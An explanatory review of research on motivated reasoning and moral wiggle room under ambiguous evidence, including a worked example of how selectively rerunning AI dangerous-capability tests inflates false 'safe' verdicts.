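# Motivated reasoning under ambiguous evidence and moral wiggle room

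## What are motivated reasoning and moral wiggle room?

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they handle the evidence, usually without their noticing. For example, someone who drinks five cups of coffee a day might read an article about a new study linking coffee to heart disease and notice that the sample was small, that heavy coffee drinkers may also smoke more, and that the researchers relied on people's memory of what they drank. These are fair points, but a tea drinker who reads the same article has no reason to look for them and may well conclude that coffee is bad for the heart.

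Francis Bacon described motivated reasoning in 1620, and psychologists have since studied it across topics from capital punishment to veganism. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) use the common example of a coffee drinker in their review of the field, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes a similar experiment of her own, in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, to whom the claim didn't apply.

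Moral wiggle room, a term from behavioural economics, is uncertainty about the facts, or about which norm applies, that lets people act selfishly and still feel or appear decent. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang coined the term in 2007 for an experiment in which many participants declined to find out, with a free click, how their choice affected someone else. This uncertainty is a property of the situation, and it gives people room to interpret evidence in a motivated way when they want to conclude that they have behaved well.

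### Kunda's account

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular answer. Researchers produce accuracy goals by giving participants more reason to avoid a wrong judgment without making any one conclusion more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Participants then rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Philip Tetlock found in the 1980s that this warning helped only when participants received it before seeing the information. It had no effect when they received it after reading the material but before giving their verdict. So an accuracy goal seems to affect how people take in the evidence, and a late reminder to be careful may do very little.

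On this account, directional goals work through the same mental processes. They affect which memories a person retrieves, which general beliefs come to mind and which rules of inference seem to apply. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why people with her personality are suited to academic work. Each of these reasons may be true, but she doesn't notice that her search was one-sided, or that with a different wish she could have made an equally respectable case for the opposite view.

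People cannot believe whatever they like. Kunda proposes that they try to build a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and that they adopt the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Epley and Gilovich (2016), in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning*, make the same correction to the saying that people believe what they want to believe. For example, a dieter who has decided to have ice cream still needs some argument that two scoops won't hurt.

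An experiment by William Klein and Kunda shows that people's wishes influence their judgments, but only within limits set by the evidence. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with or against a man whom they first saw get a perfect score on sample questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner. They also thought that luck mattered more in the game and that the average student was better at it, two beliefs that make a perfect score less impressive. Yet even his future opponents rated him above average, because they could not entirely explain away the score they had seen.

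The same thing happens when people judge themselves. In another study, Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to believe that extraversion brings success and others to believe that introversion does. Both natural extraverts and natural introverts shifted their self-descriptions toward the trait they had just heard praised, but the extraverts still described themselves as much more outgoing than the introverts did. Kunda admits that this kind of evidence is mostly indirect. It shows that something limits the bias, and she infers that people selectively consult what they know before they reach the conclusion they want.

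Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception to Kunda's assumption that people see themselves as objective and would be embarrassed to find otherwise. Their participants held some beliefs that they regarded as morally good while admitting that they lacked evidence for them. When they reasoned in a morally biased way, they often recognised the bias and approved of it. People therefore feel less need to satisfy an imagined neutral observer when they think that loyalty or respect requires them to believe something.

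### Why ambiguity matters

If Kunda is right, the clarity of the evidence limits the bias. When a result allows only one reading, a disinterested person would reject every other, so someone who wants a different conclusion can't justify it. Ambiguous evidence is evidence that a competent, disinterested person could read in more than one way. Because each of those readings would satisfy such a person, a stake in the matter can determine which one someone accepts without their having to cheat. This also makes the bias hard to detect in a single case, because the person was looking for a respectable argument and a critic who inspects the justification will find one.

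Ambiguity is different from having no information, though. Several studies had found that people who expected to date someone or talk intimately with them rated that person as more likable after reading a rich description or watching them on tape. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida found no such effect among White men who expected to date a White woman about whom they knew only trivial preferences, such as her favourite foods and colours. Kunda infers that people need some information to justify the conclusion they want, and that food preferences are not enough. These were separate studies, so some other difference between them could explain the results. Still, Hutmacher and colleagues, 35 years later, also conclude that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is open to interpretation.

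### Lying, confirmation bias and error

A motivated reasoner believes their conclusion, unlike a liar, who asserts something they believe is false. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes building a case deliberately, as a defence attorney does, from building one unknowingly, but concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. An outsider sees the same selective argument either way, and someone who starts out arguing a case for pay may come to believe it.

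Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis one already has. It overlaps with motivated reasoning, but it can occur even when people don't care whether the belief is true. The classic demonstration is Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which the experimenter gives participants the number triplet 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind it. Participants test their guesses by proposing further triplets. Most guess something like "successive even numbers" and then propose more successive even numbers. If the actual rule is "numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes to every such proposal, and participants never find out that their guess was too narrow. They make this mistake even though they have no stake in whether the answer is even numbers. Kunda suggests that motive may often only supply the starting guess. Someone who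 hopes that a date will be pleasant asks "Is my date nice?" and then looks for confirming instances, as people ordinarily do with any hypothesis.

Plain error differs from both because it has no consistent direction. A tired reader overrates some studies and underrates others, whereas a motivated judgment changes when the person's stake in the conclusion changes. The trivia experiment is useful because chance decided whether participants had the man as a partner or an opponent, and their ratings differed accordingly. Researchers have long disputed whether motive is really at work in the many studies without that kind of random assignment, or whether people are sensibly relying on what they already believed. A motivated conclusion can also be true, and the coffee study may really have been a bad one.

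### Three sources of ambiguity

Evidence can be ambiguous because the measurement is noisy. In two experiments from the 1980s, John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and their colleagues gave students a laboratory test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students told they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate and the condition as less serious than students told they did not. Every medical test is sometimes wrong, so students who wanted to doubt their result had a reason to.

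In other cases people accept the measurement but disagree about what it means. Thomas Gilovich studied fans of both teams after a game that a fluke might have decided. They all knew the score, but when researchers drew attention to the fluke, fans of the losing team recovered their faith in the team and thought it more likely to win a rematch, while fans of the winning team hardly changed their minds. After games without a fluke, fans of the losing team did lose faith, which fits the idea that they needed an acceptable excuse to keep it.

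The third source is an unclear standard. People can agree on the data and what they mean, yet have no settled standard for judging them. David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits they can define to suit themselves, such as sensitivity, than on traits with one obvious meaning. The tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a specific definition.

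These three problems call for different remedies. Repeating a noisy test reduces its error, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between fans about what a fluke implies, and more data can't determine how sensitive a person must be to count as sensitive. Many real cases involve all three problems at once. The coffee drinker can doubt the participants' memories, blame the heart disease on cigarettes, or accept the whole finding and decide that so small a risk does not count as dangerous.

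### Four kinds of moral wiggle room

The political philosopher Kai Spiekermann sorts the moral cases differently in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013). What a person ought to do depends on facts about the action (what it will do, and to whom) and facts about the norm (which rule applies, and what other people expect). A person can distort beliefs about either kind of fact, and those beliefs can be his own or somebody else's, which gives four combinations.

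| | One's own beliefs | Another person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the action | Strategic ignorance | Hiding behind a small cake |
| Facts about the norm | Biased norm perception | No experiment known in 2013 |

Strategic ignorance means avoiding available information because knowing it would make a preferred act harder to justify. Spiekermann gives the example of a frequent flyer who accepts that causing needless emissions is wrong, but avoids figures on what his own flights emit and enjoys reading about how efficient aircraft are becoming. Spiekermann thinks people have a duty to find such things out when doing so is easy and likely to improve what they do, and he regards that duty as fairly uncontroversial.

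For biased norm perception, he cites an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez. One player, the proposer, could offer to split $10 equally, to split it $8 to $2 in his own favour, or to let a coin decide between those two splits. The other player could accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. The coin toss gave the proposer more on average than an equal split did, and 81% of proposers called it fair, against 51% of receivers. Receivers stood to gain from the opposite view, so that gap alone doesn't show which side's view of the norm was biased. The players' estimates of what receivers thought are stronger evidence that the proposers were biased. Proposers estimated that 76% of receivers would think the coin toss fair, which was 25 percentage points too high, while the receivers' own estimate, 46%, was close to the actual 51%.

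Economists call it "hiding behind a small cake" when someone lets another person think there was less to share than there really was. Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner had 701 members of the public play a sharing game on the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Each player said how much they would give a stranger out of €1,000, and how much out of €3,000. A gift of exactly €500 is half of the smaller sum but an unusual share, one sixth, of the larger. When the stranger would not learn which sum was available, 7.6% of players gave exactly €500 out of the €3,000, compared with 2.6% when the stranger would learn it. The effect is modest but hard to explain except as a wish to look fair.

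In the last cell, a person misleads someone else about the norm. Spiekermann imagines a taxi driver telling a tourist that local custom calls for a generous tip. The driver, like the person doing the misleading in the newspaper game, may know the truth, whereas the flyer and the proposers must first convince themselves. The taxi and newspaper cases are therefore closer to deception than to motivated reasoning.

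### Evaluations and thresholds in AI

Companies that build AI models have to judge unclear evidence about their own products. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it must strengthen its safeguards or take some further step. Developers publish their commitments on such risks in documents such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and in many cases the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. The company also has a financial interest in the result. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an investment analyst advises prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards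 could slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic also has a reason to be cautious, since it markets itself partly on safety and would suffer if a model it had cleared went on to do serious harm. But that damage is uncertain and may come years later, while a delayed release costs money immediately.

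## How does asking "can I believe this?" rather than "must I believe this?" change the answer?

Kunda's motivated reasoner looks for a justification that a neutral observer would accept, but neutral observers can differ about how much evidence is enough. Thomas Gilovich, the psychologist who studied the sports fans, suggested in his 1991 book *How We Know What Isn't So* that people decide how much they need based on what they hope to find. They ask "Can I believe this?" about conclusions they want and "Must I believe this?" about conclusions they don't want (quoted in Goodreads' *How We Know What Isn't So Quotes*).

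### Two standards of proof

A person who asks "can I believe this?" needs one decent reason in favour and can stop looking once she has it. If she asks "must I believe this?" instead, she is looking for a reason not to, and one surviving doubt is enough for her to say no. In the coffee example, a coffee drinker who points to the small sample has found a reason why she need not believe the study, and a tea drinker who remembers an earlier study with the same result has found a reason why he may, though both could be right about the facts they mention.

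They could even agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose both put the chance that coffee damages the heart at 60%. That is more than enough for someone asking "can I believe this?" but far too low for someone asking "must I believe this?" If the chance were 2% or 99%, the choice of question would make little difference.

Either standard can be reasonable. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) gives the example of O. J. Simpson's two trials. A criminal jury, which needed proof beyond reasonable doubt, acquitted him of two murders. A civil jury, which only had to find that he was more likely than not responsible, later held him liable for the deaths. The law sets the standard by the type of trial, before anyone has heard the evidence, whereas a motivated reasoner's standard depends on which conclusion they want.

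Dawson and colleagues think people literally reason by asking one of these two questions. In two sets of studies, unpublished when they wrote, participants chose the standard of evidence that ought to settle a factual question. They tended to endorse a paraphrase of "must I believe this?" if they wanted the claim to be false, and of "can I believe this?" if they wanted it to be true. So people may know which standard they are using, and fail to notice only that they would have chosen the other one if they had wanted a different answer.

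The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives a more extreme version in *The Righteous Mind*. He writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Jonathan Haidt on Must vs. Can* (2014), that a single piece of "pseudo-evidence" is enough for people to stop thinking about a claim they like. But people need a doubt they can take seriously before they reject a claim they dislike. Dawson and colleagues report that people who were reluctant to accept a claim usually did accept it, after careful scrutiny, if the evidence was solid. The trivia experiment showed the same limit.

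### Stopping early on good news

If people hold unwelcome conclusions to a higher standard, they should spend longer examining the evidence for them. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in three experiments, published in 1992 as *Motivated Skepticism*. Two of the experiments used a fictitious enzyme deficiency, as Ditto and Jemmott had done in the 1980s, but this time participants tested themselves. Each participant put saliva on a strip of paper and watched to see if it turned green. The researchers told some of them that green meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency.

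The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result. This was bad news for the people hoping for green and good news for the rest. In the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's account, quoted by the blog Decision Science News, the people hoping for green waited longer before they gave up on the strip. Ditto and Lopez also found that participants with the bad result were more likely to repeat the test, rated it as less accurate, and listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

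The design is clever because both groups had the same practical reason to wait. If the paper was slow to react, a late change of colour would have reversed the result for either group. Someone who seemed healthy arguably had more reason to keep watching, since missing a real deficiency could be the worse mistake. But most students presumably expected to be healthy, and it may be reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully, whatever one hopes to find.

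In the remaining experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on cards, which they turned over one at a time until they felt sure. According to Gilbert, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say. People who disliked the student looked at a few, then "shrugged and called it a day". Both groups could have defended their decision, because a few bad marks are some evidence of low ability, but wanting more evidence is also sensible.

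Asymmetric scrutiny means checking unwelcome evidence harder, or for longer, than welcome evidence. Ditto and four colleagues reported further cases of it in 1998, in experiments that Dawson and colleagues cite as evidence that people think more superficially about information they like. Edwards and Smith (1996) had participants read arguments on contested issues. When an argument conflicted with their beliefs, participants took longer to evaluate it, searched their memories for material against it and judged it weaker. This study was about existing beliefs, though, and a person can believe something without wanting it to be true. The paper strip experiment is better evidence about wishes, because the researchers decided which result each participant would hope for.

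### A puzzle that people solve when they dislike the rule

Dawson and colleagues wanted to know whether people respond to unwelcome evidence only by doing more of the same thinking, or also by looking for different things. They used another of Peter Wason's puzzles, the selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel also has an even number.

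The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. People often choose the 4 and leave out the 7, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, because consonants may have even numbers too. Only about 20% of participants solve the puzzle in a typical study.

Offering people money for the right answer helps little, but telling them to try to prove the rule false helps modestly. In 1994 Klaus Fiedler and Guido Hertel combined such an instruction with a reason for suspicion. Their rule was that people who took a certain drug became immune to AIDS, and participants read that the manufacturer might be disreputable. About 35% chose the right cards. Dawson and colleagues predicted that people who wanted a rule to be false would look for exceptions without such prompting.

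In the first experiment, 44 Cornell undergraduates filled out a questionnaire about "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Other psychologists had designed it so that nearly everyone answers with mostly high or mostly low numbers, and each student could easily see which type they were. Half scored high and half low. The experimenter then described a study of Benedictine monks and Orthodox rabbis, which scientists were supposedly using to test whether every man of one type had died early. Students were randomly assigned to hear this about either the high type or the low type.

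The students saw four cards, each representing one man in the study. The visible sides read "low emotional lability", "high emotional lability", "early death" and "late death", and the students had to choose two cards to turn over. If the rule was that all low-lability men died early, the right choices were the low-lability card and the late-death card, because either might reveal a low-lability man who had died late, which would disprove the rule.

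Of the 24 students whose own type the rule linked to an early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the 20 whose type it did not. Neither the type of student nor the version of the rule made a difference by itself.

Most students in both groups correctly chose the card for the type named in the rule, so the late-death card accounts for most of the gap. Of the students who got the type card right, 11 out of 22 in the threatened group also chose the late-death card, compared with 2 out of 15 in the other group. Picking the second card at random from the remaining three would have been right a third of the time. Students with nothing at stake did worse than that, presumably because they chose the early-death card, which could agree with the rule but never refute it.

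The second experiment, with 80 students, used the original instructions, which let participants choose any number of cards. The students suggested well-known stereotypes about groups they belonged to, and the researchers turned these into rules such as "All women are bad drivers" or "All Asian Americans are smart." The success rates were as follows.

| Stereotype in the rule | About the student's own group | About another group |
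|---|---|---|
| Negative | 52% of 31 students | 16% of 25 students |
| Positive | 14% of 14 students | 20% of 10 students |

An unpleasant rule therefore made a difference only when it applied to the student. Familiarity with the stereotype doesn't seem to explain the result either, because students did no better with positive stereotypes about their own group, although that comparison included only 24 people. A woman who thinks she is a good driver also has a ready counterexample to the stereotype about women drivers, and earlier experiments had found that people do somewhat better on the selection task when they already believe the rule is false.

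The experiment with the monks and rabbis is more convincing because it randomly assigned which students faced a threatening rule. It also avoids a flaw in a 1991 study in which people tested rules about satisfied and dissatisfied car buyers. They tended to choose the "satisfied buyer" card whichever rule they tested, so they may just have preferred the pleasant card. In the Cornell experiment, the card that mattered was "late death" for everyone.

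Both experiments were small. In the first, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 12 to 60 percentage points. Wanting to reject the rule therefore probably helped, but how much is unclear. The second experiment replicated the basic finding with different material, but the same team ran it at the same university, so a replication by another laboratory would be a stronger check.

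Dawson and colleagues don't think the threat made the students better at logic, and would not expect them to do any better afterwards on a version with letters and numbers. The students were probably thinking something like "this can't be right", and that suspicion led them to the right cards. This makes it awkward to treat scepticism about unwelcome claims as the fault in motivated reasoning, since the sceptics in these experiments reasoned better than everyone else. The errors came from people who had no reason to dislike the rule and did not look for exceptions to it.

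### Rerunning only the bad results

The students in these experiments worked with evidence they were given. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* extends Gilovich's distinction to people who must collect evidence themselves and decide when they have enough, such as house buyers choosing when to stop viewing houses. They can stop as soon as the results look good and continue for as long as the results look bad.

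The effect can be large even if the person reads every result honestly. Suppose that a test flags a dangerous AI model 80% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. If the developer runs it once, a safe model is four times as likely to pass (80%) as a dangerous one (20%). This figure, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far a "safe" result should change someone's mind. If the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the test, a "safe" result leaves a 20% chance that it is dangerous.

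Now suppose that the developer accepts a "safe" result at once but reruns the test up to twice after a "danger" result, and concludes that the model is dangerous only if all three results are "danger". If the runs are independent, a dangerous model is flagged all three times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, so it passes 48.8% of the time. A safe model passes 99.2% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a "safe" verdict falls from 4 to about 2 (99.2 divided by 48.8). With the same even prior odds, the chance that a model declared safe is dangerous rises from 20% to 33%.

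The "safe" verdict covers three different sequences of results, and they don't all point the same way.

| Results in order | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if the model is safe | Developer's verdict | Chance of danger, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 80% | Safe | 20% |
| Danger, safe | 16% | 16% | Safe | 50% |
| Danger, danger, safe | 12.8% | 3.2% | Safe | 80% |
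| Danger, danger, danger | 51.2% | 0.8% | Danger | 98% |

A model that fails twice and then passes is probably dangerous, but it gets the same verdict as a model that passes the first time. The developer could defend each step of the procedure, because tests do give false alarms, repeating a test after an alarming result is ordinary good practice, and three matching results are more convincing than one. The procedure also reduces the share of safe models that the developer wrongly calls dangerous from 20% to 0.8%.

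It gets that benefit by letting more dangerous models through. If the developer ran the test three times on every model and used the majority result, a dangerous model would pass 10.4% of the time, and a safe model would fail equally often. Both error rates are lower than the 20% from a single run. Repeating a test is therefore a good idea if the developer does it regardless of the first result and counts all the results.

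Hahn and Harris (2014), who are sceptical of much of the research on motivated reasoning, distinguish selective gathering of evidence from distorted judgment of evidence a person already has. They find little evidence that wanting something to happen directly makes people think it more likely. Football fans' predictions for the 2002 and 2006 World Cups looked like wishful thinking at first, but Maya Bar-Hillel and her colleagues found that the fans' attention to particular teams explained the predictions better. Hahn and Harris also argue that selective gathering is an unreliable way to reach a desired conclusion, because people who choose where to look still can't control what they find.

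The developer in the example has more control than that, because it sees each result before deciding whether to run the test again. It also ignores the earlier "danger" results once a "safe" one arrives. Hahn and Harris would class this neglect of evidence as distorted judgment. The reruns would do no harm if the developer weighed every result properly. Two "danger" results and one "safe" result would then count as evidence of danger, as the table indicates.

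An outsider who knows the procedure can correct for it. If she knows only the final verdict and the rule for reruns, she can use a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4 and put the chance of danger at 33%. If she has the full list of results, she can get a more accurate estimate from the matching row of the table. But if the developer announces only that the model passed, she will naturally assume that it ran the test once and put the chance at 20%.

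How much to correct depends on how many reruns the developer allows and how independent they are. With up to four reruns instead of two, a dangerous model would pass 67% of the time. But if a fixed flaw in the test caused every error, each rerun would repeat the first result and the figure would stay at 20%. In practice, there may be no written rule for when to recheck a result. A team might search for bugs in the test only when a model fails it, or a company might follow up only the worrying answers to a staff survey. The bias is then harder to correct, because even the people involved may not know how many more times they would have checked if the bad result had persisted.

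## Why does a stake bias judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous?

If people need a respectable argument for the conclusion they want, the same wish should bias them more when the evidence is less clear. To test this, researchers must fix the reward for the convenient answer and vary only the clarity of the evidence. Most teams that have done this found more bias when the evidence was less clear, but one direct comparison of two kinds of uncertainty showed no difference.

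### Which die was closest?

In *Justifications Shape Ethical Blind Spots*, Pittarello, Leib and colleagues (2015) showed people a small cross on a computer screen and then six dice. Participants had to report the number on the die closest to where the cross had been. The researchers paid them according to the number they reported in one condition, so a 6 earned more than a 5, and for correct answers in the other.

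According to PsyPost's *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions* (2015), participants gave the correct number in about 84% of trials when the number they reported determined their pay, and in about 90% when accuracy did. This gap is weak evidence of bias, since people may just take more care when accuracy pays. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because participants paid by the number were more likely to report the second-closest die if its number was higher. They could have reported a 6 every time, but the cheating would have been obvious. Reporting the second-closest die was easier to excuse because anyone might honestly confuse two neighbouring dice.

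The researchers also tracked participants' eyes. When the second-closest die showed a tempting number, people spent relatively more time looking at it and less at the correct one. This suggests the reward influenced what they took in as well as what they reported, although someone who had already decided to cheat might also look at the die they were about to name.

In a second experiment, the researchers placed the cross almost midway between two dice in some trials and clearly closer to one of them in others. The reward for a higher number was the same, but participants reported the tempting number more often when the cross had been near the middle. This didn't happen when the researchers paid for accuracy, so the difficulty of the task can't explain it.

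The dice results can't show whether participants believed their own reports. Some may have seen which die was closer and lied only when they could pass the lie off as a mistake.

### Patterns that threaten a shock

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, removed the reward for a false report. In their first experiment, participants saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew that one direction, say left, carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Someone who saw a left tilt therefore gained nothing by just saying "right", though believing it might have made her less anxious for a few seconds.

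The researchers switched the threatening direction during the experiment, so a general tendency to answer "left" would cancel out. They measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money, and the last two also used new visual tasks.

| Task | Participants | Threat | Accuracy gap | Effect of harder patterns |
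|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tilt of one patch | 60 | Electric shock | 4 points | About 8 points on the hardest, 2.5 on the rest |
| Judge the tilt of one patch | 221 | Loss of 10p or £5 | 17 points | 9 points larger on the harder of two levels |
| Judge the overall tilt of eight patches | 426 | Loss of £1 | 4 points | 2 points larger on the harder half |
| Say whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | 409 | Loss of £1 | 8.5 points | 1 point larger with each of three steps in difficulty |

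Across all four experiments, participants identified 78.0% of the harmless patterns and 69.7% of the threatening ones. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

These experiments are the best evidence that ambiguity increases bias, because the team preregistered its hypotheses and found the effect with three different tasks. But the wish may not have influenced people more strongly when the patterns were hard. Suppose it always doubles the odds a person gives to the harmless pattern. Someone who was 90% sure that the pattern was threatening would still be 82% sure, and her answer wouldn't change. Someone who was 60% sure would fall to 43% and switch. The same influence produces more wrong answers when people are less certain to begin with.

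Engelmann and colleagues also offered bonuses for accuracy that were up to 200 times larger. Participants reported concentrating harder and took longer to answer, but in the first three experiments they became neither more accurate nor less biased. The patch had already vanished from the screen, so trying harder could not make it clearer.

The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so participants could count them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 38% said they had sometimes counted. The larger bonus slowed this group by about a third and made them more accurate and less biased. It had no such effect on those who never or always counted. Participants chose for themselves whether to count, so these groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a reward for accuracy reduces bias mainly when people can use the extra effort to get clearer evidence.

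### Unknown odds as an excuse

Each of those patterns had a correct answer, but many decisions depend on how much weight to give a consideration, and reasonable people differ about that. In a 1996 paper, the psychologist Christopher Hsee used the term "elastic justification" for the idea that a factor people know they should ignore influences them more when the factor they should rely on is imprecise. For example, a manager who is supposed to promote the more skilled of two employees can more easily promote his friend if the skill ratings are rough ranges rather than exact scores.

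Economists often use "ambiguity" in a narrower sense. They call a gamble risky if people know the odds, as with a coin toss, and ambiguous if they don't, as with a draw from a bag containing an unknown mix of red and blue chips. Most people prefer to know the odds. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) tested whether this preference changes when it conflicts with self-interest. They used a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much money each of two people gets. The dictator could choose a fairly equal division or an unfair one, which gave the other person less and made that person's amount depend on a lottery.

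Dictators chose the unfair division more often when the other person's lottery had unknown odds than when it had a known 50% chance. People who dislike unknown odds would be expected to do the opposite, because they should think such a lottery is worse for the recipient. An earlier version of the paper, Haisley and Weber's *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), adds that dictators kept their favourable view of the unknown odds even when the researchers paid them for accuracy.

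Ridout (2020) notes in *A Model of Justification* that when Haisley and Weber asked people to choose between the two lotteries, they preferred the known odds, so the dictators weren't simply fond of ambiguity. People who made this choice immediately before dividing the money tended not to show the bias, presumably because they had just shown that they disliked unknown odds and could no longer use a liking for them as an excuse.

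People can use risk as an excuse for selfishness even when they know the odds. Exley (2015), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, asked participants to evaluate risky payments to themselves and to a charity. When they didn't have to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they treated the two kinds of risk very similarly. When they did, they became more averse to risk in the charity's payment and less averse to risk in their own. For instance, someone might keep a sure $5 because a donation could fail to go through, but then choose a gamble for himself with the same chance of failure over a sure donation.

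Participants in Exley's experiment could use risk as an excuse without misjudging the odds, because there is no agreed answer to how much risk a reasonable person should accept. The experiment therefore shows that participants used an unclear standard in their own favor, but it doesn't show that unknown odds increase the bias.

Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, made that comparison directly, using donations with uncertain costs or uncertain benefits. Participants used unknown odds as an excuse to give less, especially when the cost of the donation was uncertain, but they used known odds to a similar extent. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people exploit any kind of uncertainty to avoid giving. This conflicts with Haisley and Weber's result, but the two teams used different decisions and recipients, which could explain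 the discrepancy.

### Convenient mistakes

People make mistakes with sums, even though a sum has one right answer and involves no uncertainty about the world. In three sets of experiments with thousands of participants, Exley and Kessler (2024, *Motivated Errors*) found that people used the possibility of an honest mistake to justify their behaviour, even in a simple setting with little scope for confusion.

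They found the same thing in more complex settings, where people made two familiar errors. One is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping information as independent, such as counting two newspaper stories as separate evidence when both rely on the same witness. The other is anchoring, where people's estimates stay too close to a number they have already seen. Psychologists usually attribute both errors to the limits of human thinking, but such limits should affect people equally whether or not the error benefits them.

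In these experiments, a careful reader could work out what the information meant, but it was unclear whether someone who got it wrong had been confused or selfish. Making the evidence clearer may therefore not remove the bias entirely, because people can still claim to be confused by information that isn't very confusing.

Fabricated data have been a problem in behavioural research on honesty. In 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a well-known paper about signing a form before filling it in, after outside researchers found that some of its data were fake. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, reproduced every reported result from the original data and code. But some participant-level data were missing, so they could not fully check whether the conclusions would hold under other reasonable analyses. Rerunning the code also can't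 establish that the data are sound, so a new experiment by another team would be a stronger test.

### A model of choosing what to believe

Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, offer a mathematical explanation for why wishes have more effect when the truth is uncertain. They imagine a person who enjoys expecting good things and can choose her beliefs, but who pays a psychological cost for departing from what an unbiased expert would believe. The cost is higher when the evidence contradicts her chosen belief more strongly. She chooses the belief that gives her the most enjoyment after subtracting this cost, and the result is

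chosen probability ∝ unbiased probability × exp(utility ÷ c)

The formula uses ∝ ("is proportional to") because she must rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Utility is how good the outcome would be for her, and c is how hard it is for her to distort her beliefs.

When there are only two possible outcomes, the formula multiplies the odds of the better one by a fixed number, exp(difference in utility ÷ c). Suppose this number is e, or about 2.72. If the unbiased probability of the better outcome is 50%, its odds rise from 1:1 to 2.72:1, which is a probability of 73%. If the unbiased probability is 2%, the odds rise from 1:49 to 2.72:49, which is a probability of only about 5%.

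| Unbiased probability of the good outcome | Chosen probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The difference is largest when the good outcome is somewhat less likely than the bad one. In that range, the person can also come to think that the good outcome is the more likely one. Caplin and Leahy suggest that this helps explain why people gamble at slightly unfavourable odds.

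They also use the formula to explain procrastination. In their example, a task takes 1 unit of effort if a person does it today. If she waits, it will take half a unit tomorrow if she is free, or 2 units the day after if she is busy tomorrow. She has a 50% chance of being free, so waiting takes 1.25 units on average and she should do the task now. With one choice of the cost parameter, the formula raises her estimate of that chance to 82%. Waiting then seems to take only 0.77 units, so she puts the task off.

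The bias can look harmless in percentage points when the bad outcome is rare. In the last row of the table, the estimated chance of the bad outcome falls from 2% to about 0.7%. That is little more than one point, but a person who made this mistake about a disaster would underestimate the danger by almost two thirds.

An outcome can be uncertain without being ambiguous. Everybody agrees that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so Caplin and Leahy think there is little room for wishful thinking about the toss. In their model, c is high in such cases. If c were ten times higher than in the table, a 50% belief would rise only to 52.5%. Whether the coin is fair is a more open question, and c may be much lower there. Ambiguity can therefore increase bias both by leaving the unbiased probability near 50% and by making that probability easier to dispute.

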